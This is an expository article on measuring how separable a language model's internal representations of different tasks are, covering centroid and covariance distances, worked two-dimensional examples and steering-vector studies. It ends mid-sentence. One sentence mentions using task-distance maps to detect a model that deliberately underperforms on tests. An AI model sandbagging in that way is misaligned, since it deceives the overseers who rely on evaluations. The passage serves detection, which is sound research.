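# Measuring how separable a model's internal representations of different tasks are

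## What is measured and why

A neural network computes its output in stages, and each stage produces an internal list of numbers. When one network does two kinds of work, such as adding numbers and judging grammar, the lists for one kind may be far from the lists for the other, or the two may overlap. *Separability* is how well an observer could tell the two kinds of work apart from these numbers, and *entanglement* is the opposite. Both terms need a stated measure, because two tasks can look well separated by the distance between their averages but mixed by another measure. Training can also make tasks more or less separable, so measuring separability before and after a period of training can help show what it did to the network.

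### From two datasets to two point clouds

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the standard picture, in which the stream starts as a fixed code for the token, and each layer's attention heads and MLP block read from the stream and add their results to it. The heads move information between tokens, while the MLP block transforms each token's numbers separately. Copying the stream at one token after some layer gives an *activation vector*, which has a few thousand entries in a typical language model. Researchers can also copy the values of the neurons inside an MLP block, and the two readings may not agree.

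A prompt of forty tokens yields forty activation vectors at every layer, so researchers must choose how to represent the prompt as a single vector. Many keep only the last token's vector, since the model predicts the next word from that position and, in the usual left-to-right design, no other position has access to the whole prompt. Others average over all tokens (mean pooling). Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, average over tokens in their language models and use the next-to-last layer unless they state otherwise. An average over a long prompt carries a lot of information about which words the prompt contains, while the last token's vector may reflect the punctuation mark or template that happens to end the prompt. The choice of layer also matters, because early layers represent something close to the input words and late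 layers something close to the answer. A reported separation therefore depends on the layer and the method of selecting or averaging tokens as much as on the two tasks.

Once those choices are fixed, the rest is bookkeeping. Let task $A$ have $n$ inputs, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be their activation vectors, each with $d$ entries. Together they form a *point cloud* in a space of $d$ dimensions. Its *centroid* is the average,

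$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i ,$$

and its *covariance matrix* is the $d \times d$ table

$$C_A = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\mu_A)(x_i-\mu_A)^{\top} .$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variances, which measure how much the cloud spreads along each dimension. The other entries show whether two dimensions tend to rise and fall together. Running a second dataset, for task $B$, through the same model with the same layer and token rule gives $\mu_B$ and $C_B$. Roughly, the centroid gives a cloud's position, and the covariance gives its extent and orientation. Two clouds can have the same centroid and covariance but different shapes, for instance if one forms a single cluster and the other forms two.

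### Why anyone wants a distance between tasks

This procedure treats a task only as a set of inputs. Kaarel (2024), in the LessWrong post *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, likewise uses a working definition in which a task is specified by a dataset, either of inputs or of input-output pairs. Kaarel presents the post as a quick sketch. It lists candidate distances and proposes toy tasks for checking them, but reports no experiments. It also clearly explains what the distances would be for.

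Kaarel starts from the idea that a language model might consist of many simple algorithms for particular tasks, plus a mechanism that determines which to run on a given input. Some pairs of tasks would then share more computation than others, and one could arrange the tasks in a tree, with those that share the most on neighbouring branches. Any detailed explanation of the model would have to be consistent with this tree, and the tree would be useful for interpretability even before anyone had fully worked out a single algorithm.

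Unlearning, the deliberate removal of a capability, is a more practical motive. Kaarel's example is a model that can help design vaccines but not bioweapons. If two tasks are close enough, removing one capability will damage the other, and a map of the distances between tasks would show in advance which combinations of capabilities are feasible. The map could also help detect a model that deliberately underperforms on a test, because a poor score would look odd beside good scores on neighbouring tasks.

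People say that one model generalizes "further" than another, but they have no unit for that distance. A good measure of the distance between tasks might provide one, which might even apply to humans. Kaarel also suggests comparing how inputs cluster at successive checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training) to find out when the model first treats certain inputs alike.

*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* proposes taking activation vectors for both tasks, perhaps from a middle layer, and computing the distance between the two averages. If similar tasks make activations vary along similar directions instead of landing in similar places, one should compare the covariance matrices. Kaarel doesn't expect a single similarity score from any such method to mean much without scores for other pairs of tasks to compare it with. Other task distances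 don't use activations. They compare the gradients of the loss (the directions in which each task would push the model's weights) or measure transfer, meaning how much training on one task helps with another. *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks* (2023) gives an example of transfer, in which supervised training on one task led to a surprising amount of progress even on tasks that seemed quite unlike it.

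The post's most important caveat about the definition is that a dataset that looks like one task to a person may not form a natural cluster for the model. The dataset may leave out inputs that the model processes in the same way as the ones it includes, or group together inputs that the model processes very differently. Kaarel thinks this kind of mismatch is plausibly the default.

Later evidence suggests that a model may process the same task differently in different formats. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, they estimated which MLP neurons contributed most to the model's answer and kept the top 1%. They then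 divided the number of neurons two formats shared by the number in either set. This overlap was 0.145 for digits and English and 0.069 for digits and Italian. It is therefore unclear whether addition here is one task or four. Wording doesn't always matter this much, since in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), two styles of prompting for the same task shared on average 73% of one class of task-related attention heads. A sensible precaution is to split a task's dataset by format or source and measure the distance between the halves before interpreting the task's distance from another.

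### Three questions that look alike

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model that does addition and translation. It could ask whether the model's internal representations of the two tasks lie far apart. This is the question of separability, which compares different inputs to the same model. Each task's inputs produce a cloud of representations, and the points in the two clouds have no natural pairing because no particular translation corresponds to a given sum.

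A researcher could also ask whether fine-tuning changed how the model represents the sums. The inputs are the same before and after fine-tuning, so each representation from the original model has a corresponding one from the fine-tuned model. Similarity indices such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) rely on this pairing. A change of this kind between checkpoints is called *representational drift*.

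Another question is whether addition and translation share computation, meaning that the same parts of the network do the same job for both. Looking at activations can suggest an answer, but the standard test is an intervention. Saha and colleagues use double dissociation, a criterion from neuroscience, which requires that disabling one part of the network harms task A but not task B, and that disabling another part does the reverse.

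Papers slide between these questions easily, partly because all of them get phrased in terms of "similar representations".

A model's representations can drift without changing how separable two tasks are. If fine-tuning applied the same rotation to every activation vector, the vectors would change, but the two tasks' clouds of activations would keep their shapes and the distance between them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much a network's internal representations can change without affecting its output. In the basic case, a two-layer linear network maps an input $x$ to $W_2 W_1 x$, so the hidden activations are $W_1 x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output unchanged. If $Q$ is a rotation, the separation of two tasks in the hidden layer is also unchanged. If $Q$ stretches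 one axis, the distance between the tasks' centroids can change even though the network's behaviour does not. A small shift confined to the few directions that distinguish two tasks could also greatly change their separation while barely changing a drift index that sums over all directions.

Braun and colleagues give an extreme example of how much a network's internal representations can change without changing its behaviour. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted it until the hidden activations of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, with every predicted label on the training set unchanged. This shows that behaviour alone does not fix the representation, but it is poor evidence that real models vary this freely. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a representation by accident, and Braun and colleagues also prove that the linear networks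 most robust to noise in their weights have a similarity structure that the training data fully determine.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) appears to contradict this, but mostly because it uses the word "functional" differently. In that paper, functional similarity concerns what could be extracted from a representation. Representational similarity is then its strictest case, where the target is the input itself, so similar representations guarantee functional similarity for every deterministic task. Braun and colleagues use "functional" to mean what the whole network outputs, and two networks with identical hidden layers can still produce different outputs from them.

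Separability is also an unreliable guide to how much computation tasks share, and there is evidence of this from large models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. They estimated which neurons mattered most to the answer on each task, then grouped tasks by the neurons they had in common. The grouping matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Disabling one task's top neurons cut accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in its domain and 2.5 points on tasks outside it. For one of the models, they also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their centroids, computed from the averaged token codes that enter the model before its first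 layer. The index for this grouping was 0.04, no better than chance, so these centroids were no guide to which tasks shared neurons. Input codes are the least favourable place to look, since the model has computed nothing yet, and centroids from a middle layer might do much better.

In middle layers, separability measures can also understate differences between tasks, because a feature the network computes may account for little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear, and got both right on new data. At the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the nonlinear one for around 5%. Measures that weight directions by their variance will mostly reflect the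 simple feature, so two tasks that differed only in the nonlinear one could look nearly identical even if the network processed them quite differently.

Even with interventions, how much computation two tasks appear to share depends on the size of the parts being compared. Li and Subramani extracted circuits, the small sets of components responsible for a behaviour, for six tasks in five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits overlapped heavily even for unrelated tasks. Under one of their two extraction methods, disabling a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit did. When the parts were single neurons, this gap was 29.4 points.

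Separability also depends on the choice of axes. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 small cognitive tasks. In one type of network, no division of the neurons into two groups gave a clear double dissociation between responding opposite to a stimulus and comparing two stimuli. Their index was 0.00 when they assigned neurons by how strongly each task drove them. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed rotations of the activation space, and so looked for separate directions instead of separate neurons, which showed that the tasks used the same neurons in separable ways.

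A shared component may also function differently in each task. An attention head that serves two tasks can respond to different facts in each and affect later components differently. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) focuses on this possibility. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), the circuits for parsing arithmetic expressions and for parsing sentences sometimes clustered together, yet neither circuit could perform the other's task. De Varda and colleagues likewise caution that the shared neurons they found do not show that the tasks share an algorithm.

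This leaves a gap in the programme that Kaarel sketched. Unlearning and interpretability require knowing what computation the tasks share, but centroids and covariances measure how separable their representations are. Separability may well predict shared computation in a given model, but testing this requires intervening on the model.

### An example in two dimensions

Four artificial two-dimensional Gaussian clouds can show how the measures differ. The dimensions of each cloud are uncorrelated, and the means and variances have no sampling error. Task $A$ is the reference, and $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ are three alternative tasks to compare with it.

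| Cloud | Mean | Variances | Relation to $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | (0, 0) | (4, 1) | the reference |
| $B_1$ | (2, 0) | (4, 1) | same shape, moved along the wide axis |
| $B_2$ | (0, 2) | (4, 1) | same shape, moved along the narrow axis |
| $B_3$ | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | same centre, turned by 90 degrees |

$A$ can be pictured as a horizontal oval, densest in the middle. $B_1$ is the same oval shifted lengthwise, so it still overlaps much of $A$. $B_2$ is the oval shifted up by the same distance, along $A$'s short axis. $B_3$ is the oval rotated 90 degrees about its centre, so it crosses $A$ in the middle and extends above and below it.

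## Distances between the averages of two tasks

The simplest measure of separability is the distance between two centroids, but it ignores the clouds' shapes. In the example, the centroids of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 2 units from the centroid of $A$, yet $B_2$ is easier to tell from $A$ because it moved along the ovals' short axis. If a point is equally likely to come from either cloud, an ideal guesser who knows the exact shape of both clouds names the right one 69.1% of the time for $A$ and $B_1$, and 84.1% of the time for $A$ and $B_2$.

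Centroid-based measures differ mainly in how they account for spread, if they do so at all.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Let $\Delta = \mu_B - \mu_A$ be the difference between the two centroids. The Euclidean distance is its length,

$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{d} \Delta_k^2} .$$

The Euclidean distance between two tasks' centroids, or average activations, can be computed from the centroids alone and ranges from 0 to infinity. Its unit is arbitrary. If a layer multiplied all its activations by ten, the distance would grow tenfold, but the two tasks' activations would overlap exactly as much as before. Comparing a distance of 40 at one layer with 80 at another therefore gives little information about which layer separates the tasks better, and the same is true of comparisons between checkpoints.

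Cosine distance removes the unit by comparing only the directions of the centroids as seen from the origin:

$$1 - \frac{\mu_A \cdot \mu_B}{\|\mu_A\|\,\|\mu_B\|} .$$

Cosine distance is 0 when the averages point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used it to study classifiers that detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. For each risk factor, such as immigration or financial crisis, they averaged the representations of posts on that topic, separately averaged those of unrelated posts, and took the cosine distance between the two averages. They argue that if a model represents concepts as directions, an angle measures the relevant difference and ignores magnitude. They report that adding synthetic posts on rare topics to the training data made those topics more distinct.

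This cosine distance was computed on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The feature values cannot be negative, so the angle between two averages is at most 90 degrees and the distance is at most 1. Cosine distance on raw activations can reach 2, so the two measurements are on different scales.

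The more basic problem with cosine distance is that it depends on where the origin is. In the example it is undefined, because $A$'s centroid is the origin. Moving every point 10 units to the right would leave the overlap between the clouds unchanged, but the cosine distance would be 0 from $A$ to $B_1$ and 0.019 from $A$ to $B_2$. Moving every point 10 units up instead would swap the two values.

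With only two tasks, subtracting the average of all the data first makes the cosine distance uninformative. If the datasets are the same size, the overall average lies exactly halfway between the two centroids, so after the subtraction they point in opposite directions and their cosine distance is 2 for any pair of tasks. Subtracting an average over many tasks makes more sense, though the result then depends on which tasks are included.

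### Dividing by the total spread

Distances within a task provide a natural unit. One common approach compares how far apart points from different tasks are with how far apart points from the same task are. With squared distances and large datasets, the ratio simplifies to

$$R = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between tasks}}{\text{mean squared distance within tasks}} = 1 + \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{\operatorname{tr} C_A + \operatorname{tr} C_B} .$$

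Here $\operatorname{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a covariance matrix's diagonal entries, and it equals the cloud's total variance over all dimensions. The ratio is 1 when the centroids coincide and has no upper limit. Computing it requires all the activation vectors, not only their averages, but it no longer depends on the unit or the origin.

The entanglement score turns the comparison upside down. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues introduced it in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), for a set of training examples that a model should forget and a set that it should retain. (Whether the score predicts how hard the forgetting is needs separate evidence.) For two tasks $A$ and $B$ with $n_A$ and $n_B$ inputs, their formula is

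$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}\|x_i-\mu_A\|^2 + \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j \in B}\|x_j-\mu_B\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_A-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_B-\mu\|^2\right)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the inputs together. The numerator is the total variance within the two sets, and the denominator measures how far their centroids lie from the common centre. A high score means entangled and a score near 0 means well separated.

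The score depends on the sizes of the datasets because it uses a common centre. For $A$ and $B_1$ with equal numbers of inputs, the score is 10. If $A$ had nine times as many inputs as $B_1$, the common centre would move towards $A$ and the score would fall to about 6.1, even though neither cloud had changed. Forget sets are usually much smaller than retain sets, so two scores are comparable only if the ratio of dataset sizes is the same for both.

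With equal-sized datasets, $R$ and the entanglement score can each be computed from the other. Let $q = \|\Delta\|^2 / (\operatorname{tr} C_A + \operatorname{tr} C_B)$. Then $R = 1 + q$ and $\mathrm{ES} = 4/q$, so both scores give the same ranking of task pairs by separability. The quantity $q$ also appears in the literature as a signal-to-noise ratio.

All of these scores are the same for $B_1$ and $B_2$. Both clouds moved 2 units and every cloud has a total variance of 5, so $q = 4/10$ for both. $B_2$ is easier to identify because of which direction is wide and which is narrow, and adding up the variances discards that information.

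### Measuring spread in the right direction

The discriminability index $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") keeps some of that information. The procedure projects every activation vector onto the line through the two centroids, which turns each input into a single number, and divides the gap between the two averages by the typical standard deviation on that line:

$$d' = \frac{|m_A - m_B|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}(s_A^2+s_B^2)}} ,$$

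where $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of each task's projected points. It runs from 0 upward. For $B_1$ the line runs along the wide axis, where the standard deviation is 2, so $d' = 1$. For $B_2$ it runs along the narrow axis, where the standard deviation is 1, so $d' = 2$.

Fisher's discriminant ratio is nearly the same thing,

$$F = \frac{(m_A - m_B)^2}{s_A^2+s_B^2} = \frac{(d')^2}{2} ,$$

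which gives 0.5 for $B_1$ and 2 for $B_2$. Zhang and Rayz (2026), in *From Execution to Education*, used it to compare layers in two Qwen3 models with the same 48-layer design, one general and one specialized for code. They asked both models to make 2,520 programming tasks harder or easier and recorded activations at the last token of the instruction. The general model separated the two kinds of request more clearly, in its middle layers, than the coding model did.

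The formula applies to single numbers and can be extended to vectors in more than one way. Projecting onto the centroid line gives the values above. Adding up the squared differences and the variances over all dimensions gives $q$, which is 0.4 for both $B_1$ and $B_2$. Averaging a separate ratio for each dimension gives 0.25 for $B_1$ and 1 for $B_2$. A published "Fisher ratio" for activation vectors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

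The centroid line isn't always the best line to project onto. Suppose a cloud $B_4$ has the same shape as $A$ but is shifted 2 units diagonally, to $(1.41, 1.41)$. On the centroid line, $d'$ is 1.26 and the best cut-off classifies 73.6% of points correctly. Tilting the line towards the narrow axis reduces the gap between the averages but reduces the spread proportionally more, and the best tilt raises accuracy to 78.5%.

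Mahalanobis distance is the value of $d'$ at the best tilt. Let $C = \frac{1}{2}(C_A + C_B)$ be the average of the two covariance matrices. Then

$$D_M = \sqrt{\Delta^{\top} C^{-1} \Delta} .$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ rescales the space so that one unit in any direction is one standard deviation. $D_M$ runs from 0 upward and is never smaller than $d'$ on the centroid line. It is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the activations, including the stretching of an axis that changes a Euclidean distance without changing the network's behaviour. For Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, the ideal guesser's accuracy is $\Phi(D_M/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The distances of 1 for $B_1$ and 2 for $B_2$ give the accuracies of 69.1% and 84.1% given earlier.

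The name $d'$ can mislead because *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) uses it for the Mahalanobis distance. The paper shows that this distance equals a one-dimensional $d'$ if one measures the spread along a slice through the cloud on the centroid line. A slice includes only points that lie on the line, while a projection moves every point onto it. The slice is narrower than the projection unless the line follows one of the cloud's axes, as it does for $B_1$ and $B_2$. For $B_4$, the slice gives a $d'$ of 1.58 and the projection gives 1.26.

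| Measure | $A$ and $B_1$ | $A$ and $B_2$ | $A$ and $B_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Between-to-within ratio $R$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Entanglement score, equal datasets | 10 | 10 | infinite |
| $d'$ on the centroid line | 1 | 2 | undefined |
| Fisher's ratio on the centroid line | 0.5 | 2 | undefined |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ideal guesser's accuracy | 69.1% | 84.1% | 70.5% |

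None of the measures in the table detects any difference between $A$ and $B_3$, because the two centroids coincide and $\Delta$ is therefore zero, whatever the denominator. But the ideal guesser does slightly better on this pair than on $A$ and $B_1$, by guessing $A$ whenever a point lies further from the centre horizontally than vertically. With real data the two averages would never coincide exactly, and software would return a value of $d'$ along a line whose direction was determined entirely by sampling noise.

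### Anisotropy

In the example, the wide axis has only four times the variance of the narrow one. The imbalance is much greater in language models. Their activations are *anisotropic*, meaning they vary much more in some directions than in others, and a few "rogue dimensions" can account for most of the total variance.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent dimensions. In 999 of them, each task's cloud has a standard deviation of 1 and the centroids differ by 0.2. In the last, rogue dimension, the standard deviation is 100 and the centroids differ by 10, a tenth of a standard deviation. The small differences add up to a Mahalanobis distance of 6.3, and the rogue dimension contributes almost nothing to it. At that distance, the ideal guesser is right 99.9% of the time.

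The noisy dimension nonetheless accounts for 71% of the squared Euclidean distance. It also tilts the line between the centroids towards its own axis, and the clouds overlap almost completely along that line. $d'$ there is 0.14, which corresponds to 52.8% accuracy, barely above chance. So $d'$, which was correct for $B_1$ and $B_2$, can fail badly when a noisy dimension shifts a little between tasks.

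Cosine distance has a further problem if the rogue dimension also has a large average. Suppose its average is 300 for the first task and 310 for the second, while the average in each remaining dimension is 0 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Both centroids then point almost exactly along the rogue dimension, so the cosine distance between them is only 0.0002, even though the tasks are nearly perfectly separable.

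Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation first would solve this particular case but not the general one, because a high-variance direction may be a mixture of many dimensions, none of which looks unusual by itself. Only the full covariance matrix captures such mixtures.

### Why the Concept Allocation Zone measure leaves out covariance

Mahalanobis distance seems the obvious choice, then, but researchers often avoid it, and one of them has set out the reasons and the costs unusually clearly. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, wanted to follow how a concept becomes separable from layer to layer. He used 35 language models and seven concepts, such as credibility, negation and sentiment, with 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each. His separation measure at layer $l$ is

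$$S(l) = \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr} C_A + \operatorname{tr} C_B\right)}} ,$$

with the centroids and covariances of the two classes of text at that layer. He divides by the spread because raw centroid distances mislead when some layers have more diffuse activations than others. He rejects Mahalanobis distance because it requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is unreliable with so many dimensions unless one adds a correction. The traces, by contrast, take one pass over the data, need no training and remain numerically stable.

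$S$ is another version of $q$, since $S = \sqrt{2q}$, and it equals 0.89 for both $B_1$ and $B_2$. Henry concedes that $S$ is not Fisher's criterion, that two layers with equal $S$ can differ in how separable they are for the best possible classifier, and that the anisotropy of residual streams makes this a real concern. But his plainer reading of a low $S$, that the two groups "are still jumbled together", goes too far. A high $S$ is better evidence of separation than a low $S$ is of overlap. In the 1,000-dimensional case, $S$ is 0.11 although the groups are almost perfectly separable.

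The trade-off may still be reasonable for Henry, who wants to find where a curve rises and falls. In the 48-layer GPT-2-XL, for example, separation for credibility peaks at layer 45 with $S = 1.17$. Many curves have several peaks, and his detector divides the curves into an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model. But if anisotropy changes with depth, so does the relation between $S$ and real separability, and some peaks could reflect changes in the rogue dimensions rather than in the concept. Henry also tracks the share of variance in the widest direction, which gives some indication of this problem.

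Results based on these curves have proved unreliable. The first version of the paper reported that concepts peak in a fairly consistent order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.473. Henry recomputed the correlation as 0.05 for the second version and withdrew the claim, and none of his seven predictions is now confirmed.

His tests of whether the peaks matter to how the model works are also partly circular, as he acknowledges. He deletes the direction between the centroids and checks how far separation falls, but at the layer of the deletion it must fall to zero by construction, so only the effect on later layers is informative. A small behavioural test without this flaw compared deletions at peak layers with deletions at matched control layers and found no difference beyond chance.

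### Separation and steering

Steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour while it runs, gives better evidence that centroid measures track something real. A *steering vector* is the difference between two centroids, one from prompts that end with an answer showing some behaviour and the other from the same prompts with the opposite answer. Adding the vector to the model's activations should push the model towards the behaviour, but this works much better for some behaviours than for others. The two clouds here belong to two answers rather than two tasks, but the measurement is the same.

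Joschka Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked whether separability predicts which behaviours respond to steering. He used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour, and the thirteenth layer of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, he built a steering vector from 250 pairs of activations and tested it on 500 other prompts. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all prompts, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets.

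Datasets with a higher $d'$ on the centroid line were easier to steer. The rank correlations were statistically significant for all three of his outcomes: the average size of the effect, the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, and an overall ranking of the datasets by steerability. A shorter paper from the same project, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern.

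Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets. They used $q$, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio, instead of $d'$. They computed $q$ on half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half, at many layers. The correlation between $q$ and steerability was 0.76 over all the models together, so $q$ accounts for a little more than half of the variation in steerability. In individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 and the rank correlation from 0.62 to 0.79.

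The correlation might arise because some datasets are easy to steer at every layer, or because some layers are good places to steer with any dataset. Removing the average differences between layers left a correlation of 0.74 and a rank correlation of 0.72. Removing the average differences between datasets left 0.74 and 0.56. The lower rank correlation suggests that the score is somewhat less useful for choosing a layer than for predicting which behaviours will respond. Each combination of dataset and layer counted as a separate observation, but neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the effective number of observations is smaller than the number of combinations.

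The relationship between $q$ and steerability may be partly arithmetic. Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises as they multiply the steering vector by larger numbers. They don't rescale the vectors to a common length, so centroids that are farther apart produce a larger change in the activations at every multiplier, and the same distance is in the numerator of $q$. On the datasets about personality and attitudes, they also tested the numerator and denominator separately, and the full ratio predicted steerability better than either part in every model but one. Vector length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole relationship.

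They also propose that a high $q$ is a sign that the steering vector points in the right direction. In artificial data where they had planted the true direction of a feature, $q$ had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference between centroids matched that direction. This explanation is plausible, but the artificial data assume that each behaviour has a single true direction, which is in doubt for real models.

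$q$ predicts steering well even though it cannot distinguish $B_1$ from $B_2$. Perhaps the clouds for different behaviours at one layer have similar shapes, so total variance is a fair substitute for variance in the relevant direction. It may also help that steering uses the raw difference between centroids, whether or not that direction best separates the clouds.

Braun recomputed $d'$ along the direction from linear discriminant analysis, the best tilt described above, and the values did not correlate significantly with those on the centroid line. Even the least steerable datasets separated completely along this direction. But that is weak evidence about the model, because he fitted the direction to 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions and measured the separation on the same points. With fewer points than dimensions, a direction that separates them almost always exists, even if the labels are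 random.

Both studies describe their findings as correlational. A behaviour that the model represents along one consistent direction would produce well-separated clouds and respond well to steering, without either causing the other. So training that pushed the clouds apart might not make a behaviour easier to steer. Both studies also measured steering by the model's preference between fixed multiple-choice answers, which may not fully carry over to its free-form answers.

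## Comparing how the activations of two tasks vary

Two tasks can have the same average activation and still be distinguishable. For example, $A$ and $B_3$ share a centre but spread in different directions. This could happen in a language model if its activations for addition and translation had the same average, but those for addition varied mainly with the size of the sum and those for translation varied mainly with the length of the sentence. Detecting this difference requires comparing the two tasks' covariance matrices.

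There are several ways to compare how the activations of two tasks vary. They differ in what they count as a large difference, whether they require inverting a matrix, and whether the result depends on the coordinates used to describe the activations.

### Subtracting one covariance matrix from the other

The most direct method subtracts one matrix from the other, entry by entry, and measures the size of what remains. The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the average size of the two matrices removes the unit:

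$$\tilde F = \frac{\|C_A - C_B\|_F}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|C_A\|_F + \|C_B\|_F\right)} .$$

For $A$ and $B_3$, the difference has 3 and $-3$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{18} = 4.24$. Each covariance matrix has a norm of $\sqrt{17} = 4.12$, so $\tilde F = 1.03$. For $A$ and either $B_1$ or $B_2$, $\tilde F$ is 0 because the clouds differ only in position.

The maximum of $\tilde F$ depends on the relative sizes of the two matrices. If their norms are equal, the maximum is $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), reached when the clouds vary along entirely perpendicular directions. If one cloud is much larger than the other, the limit rises towards 2. A difference in size alone can also produce a high value. For example, moving every point of $A$ to twice its distance from the centre would quadruple every variance. The old and new clouds would have the same shape and orientation,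 but $\tilde F$ between them would be 1.2, which is higher than the value for $B_3$.

### Moving one cloud onto the other

The Bures distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to give it the covariance of the other. Its square is

$$d_{\mathrm{Bures}}^2 = \operatorname{tr} C_A + \operatorname{tr} C_B - 2\operatorname{tr}\left(C_A^{1/2}\, C_B\, C_A^{1/2}\right)^{1/2} ,$$

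where $C^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $C$ when multiplied by itself. The formula goes by different names in different fields. As *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (2017) explains, it is the Bures distance in quantum information and the Wasserstein metric in statistics and optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another.

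For $A$ and $B_3$, both traces are 5 and the last trace is $2 + 2 = 4$, so the squared distance is $5 + 5 - 2 \cdot 4 = 2$. The smallest average squared movement that turns $A$ into $B_3$ comes from halving every point's horizontal coordinate and doubling its vertical one, which contributes 1 horizontally and 1 vertically. Rotating $A$ by 90 degrees would also turn it into $B_3$, but the average squared movement would be 10.

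Adding the squared distance between the centroids gives the squared Fréchet distance,

$$d_{\mathrm{Fr}}^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + d_{\mathrm{Bures}}^2 .$$

People evaluate image generators by applying this formula to the activations of an image classifier, and they call the result the Fréchet inception distance. The formula gives 4 for both $B_1$ and $B_2$, and 2 for $B_3$. Like Euclidean distance, it cannot distinguish $B_1$ from $B_2$. It also puts $B_3$ closest to $A$, although $B_3$ is slightly easier to identify than $B_1$.

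The formula uses just the means and covariances, so it gives the exact Wasserstein distance for Gaussian clouds but only a lower bound for other shapes. *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023) calls the exact distance between a cloud and its rotated copy "unexpectedly tricky" to compute.

The Bures distance has one great practical advantage, which is that it needs no inverse. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ points has variance in at most $n-1$ directions. With 100 sentences and 2,880 dimensions, at least 2,781 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the matrix has no inverse. *Barycenter Estimation of Positive Semi-Definite Matrices with Bures-Wasserstein Distance* (2023) extends the distance to such matrices. (The estimate may still be poor, of course.)

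### Counting in standard deviations

The Bhattacharyya distance takes account of how wide the clouds are in each direction. For Gaussian clouds it is

$$D_B = \frac{1}{8}\,\Delta^{\top} C^{-1} \Delta + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det C}{\sqrt{\det C_A \,\det C_B}} ,$$

where $C$ is again the average of the two covariance matrices. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by 8. The second uses determinants, which are the products of the variances along each cloud's own axes, and it is zero only if the covariances are equal.

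For $A$ and $B_3$, the average covariance matrix has variances of 2.5 and 2.5, so its determinant is 6.25. Each cloud's own covariance matrix has a determinant of 4. The distance $D_B$ is therefore $\frac{1}{2}\ln(6.25/4) = 0.223$, compared with 0.125 for $B_1$ and 0.5 for $B_2$. Ranking the three tasks by their distance from $A$ gives the same order as ranking them by the ideal guesser's accuracy. In general, the guesser's error rate is at most $\frac{1}{2}e^{-D_B}$, which guarantees at least 60% accuracy on $A$ and $B_3$.

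The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence asks how badly a Gaussian fitted to task $B$ describes the points of task $A$:

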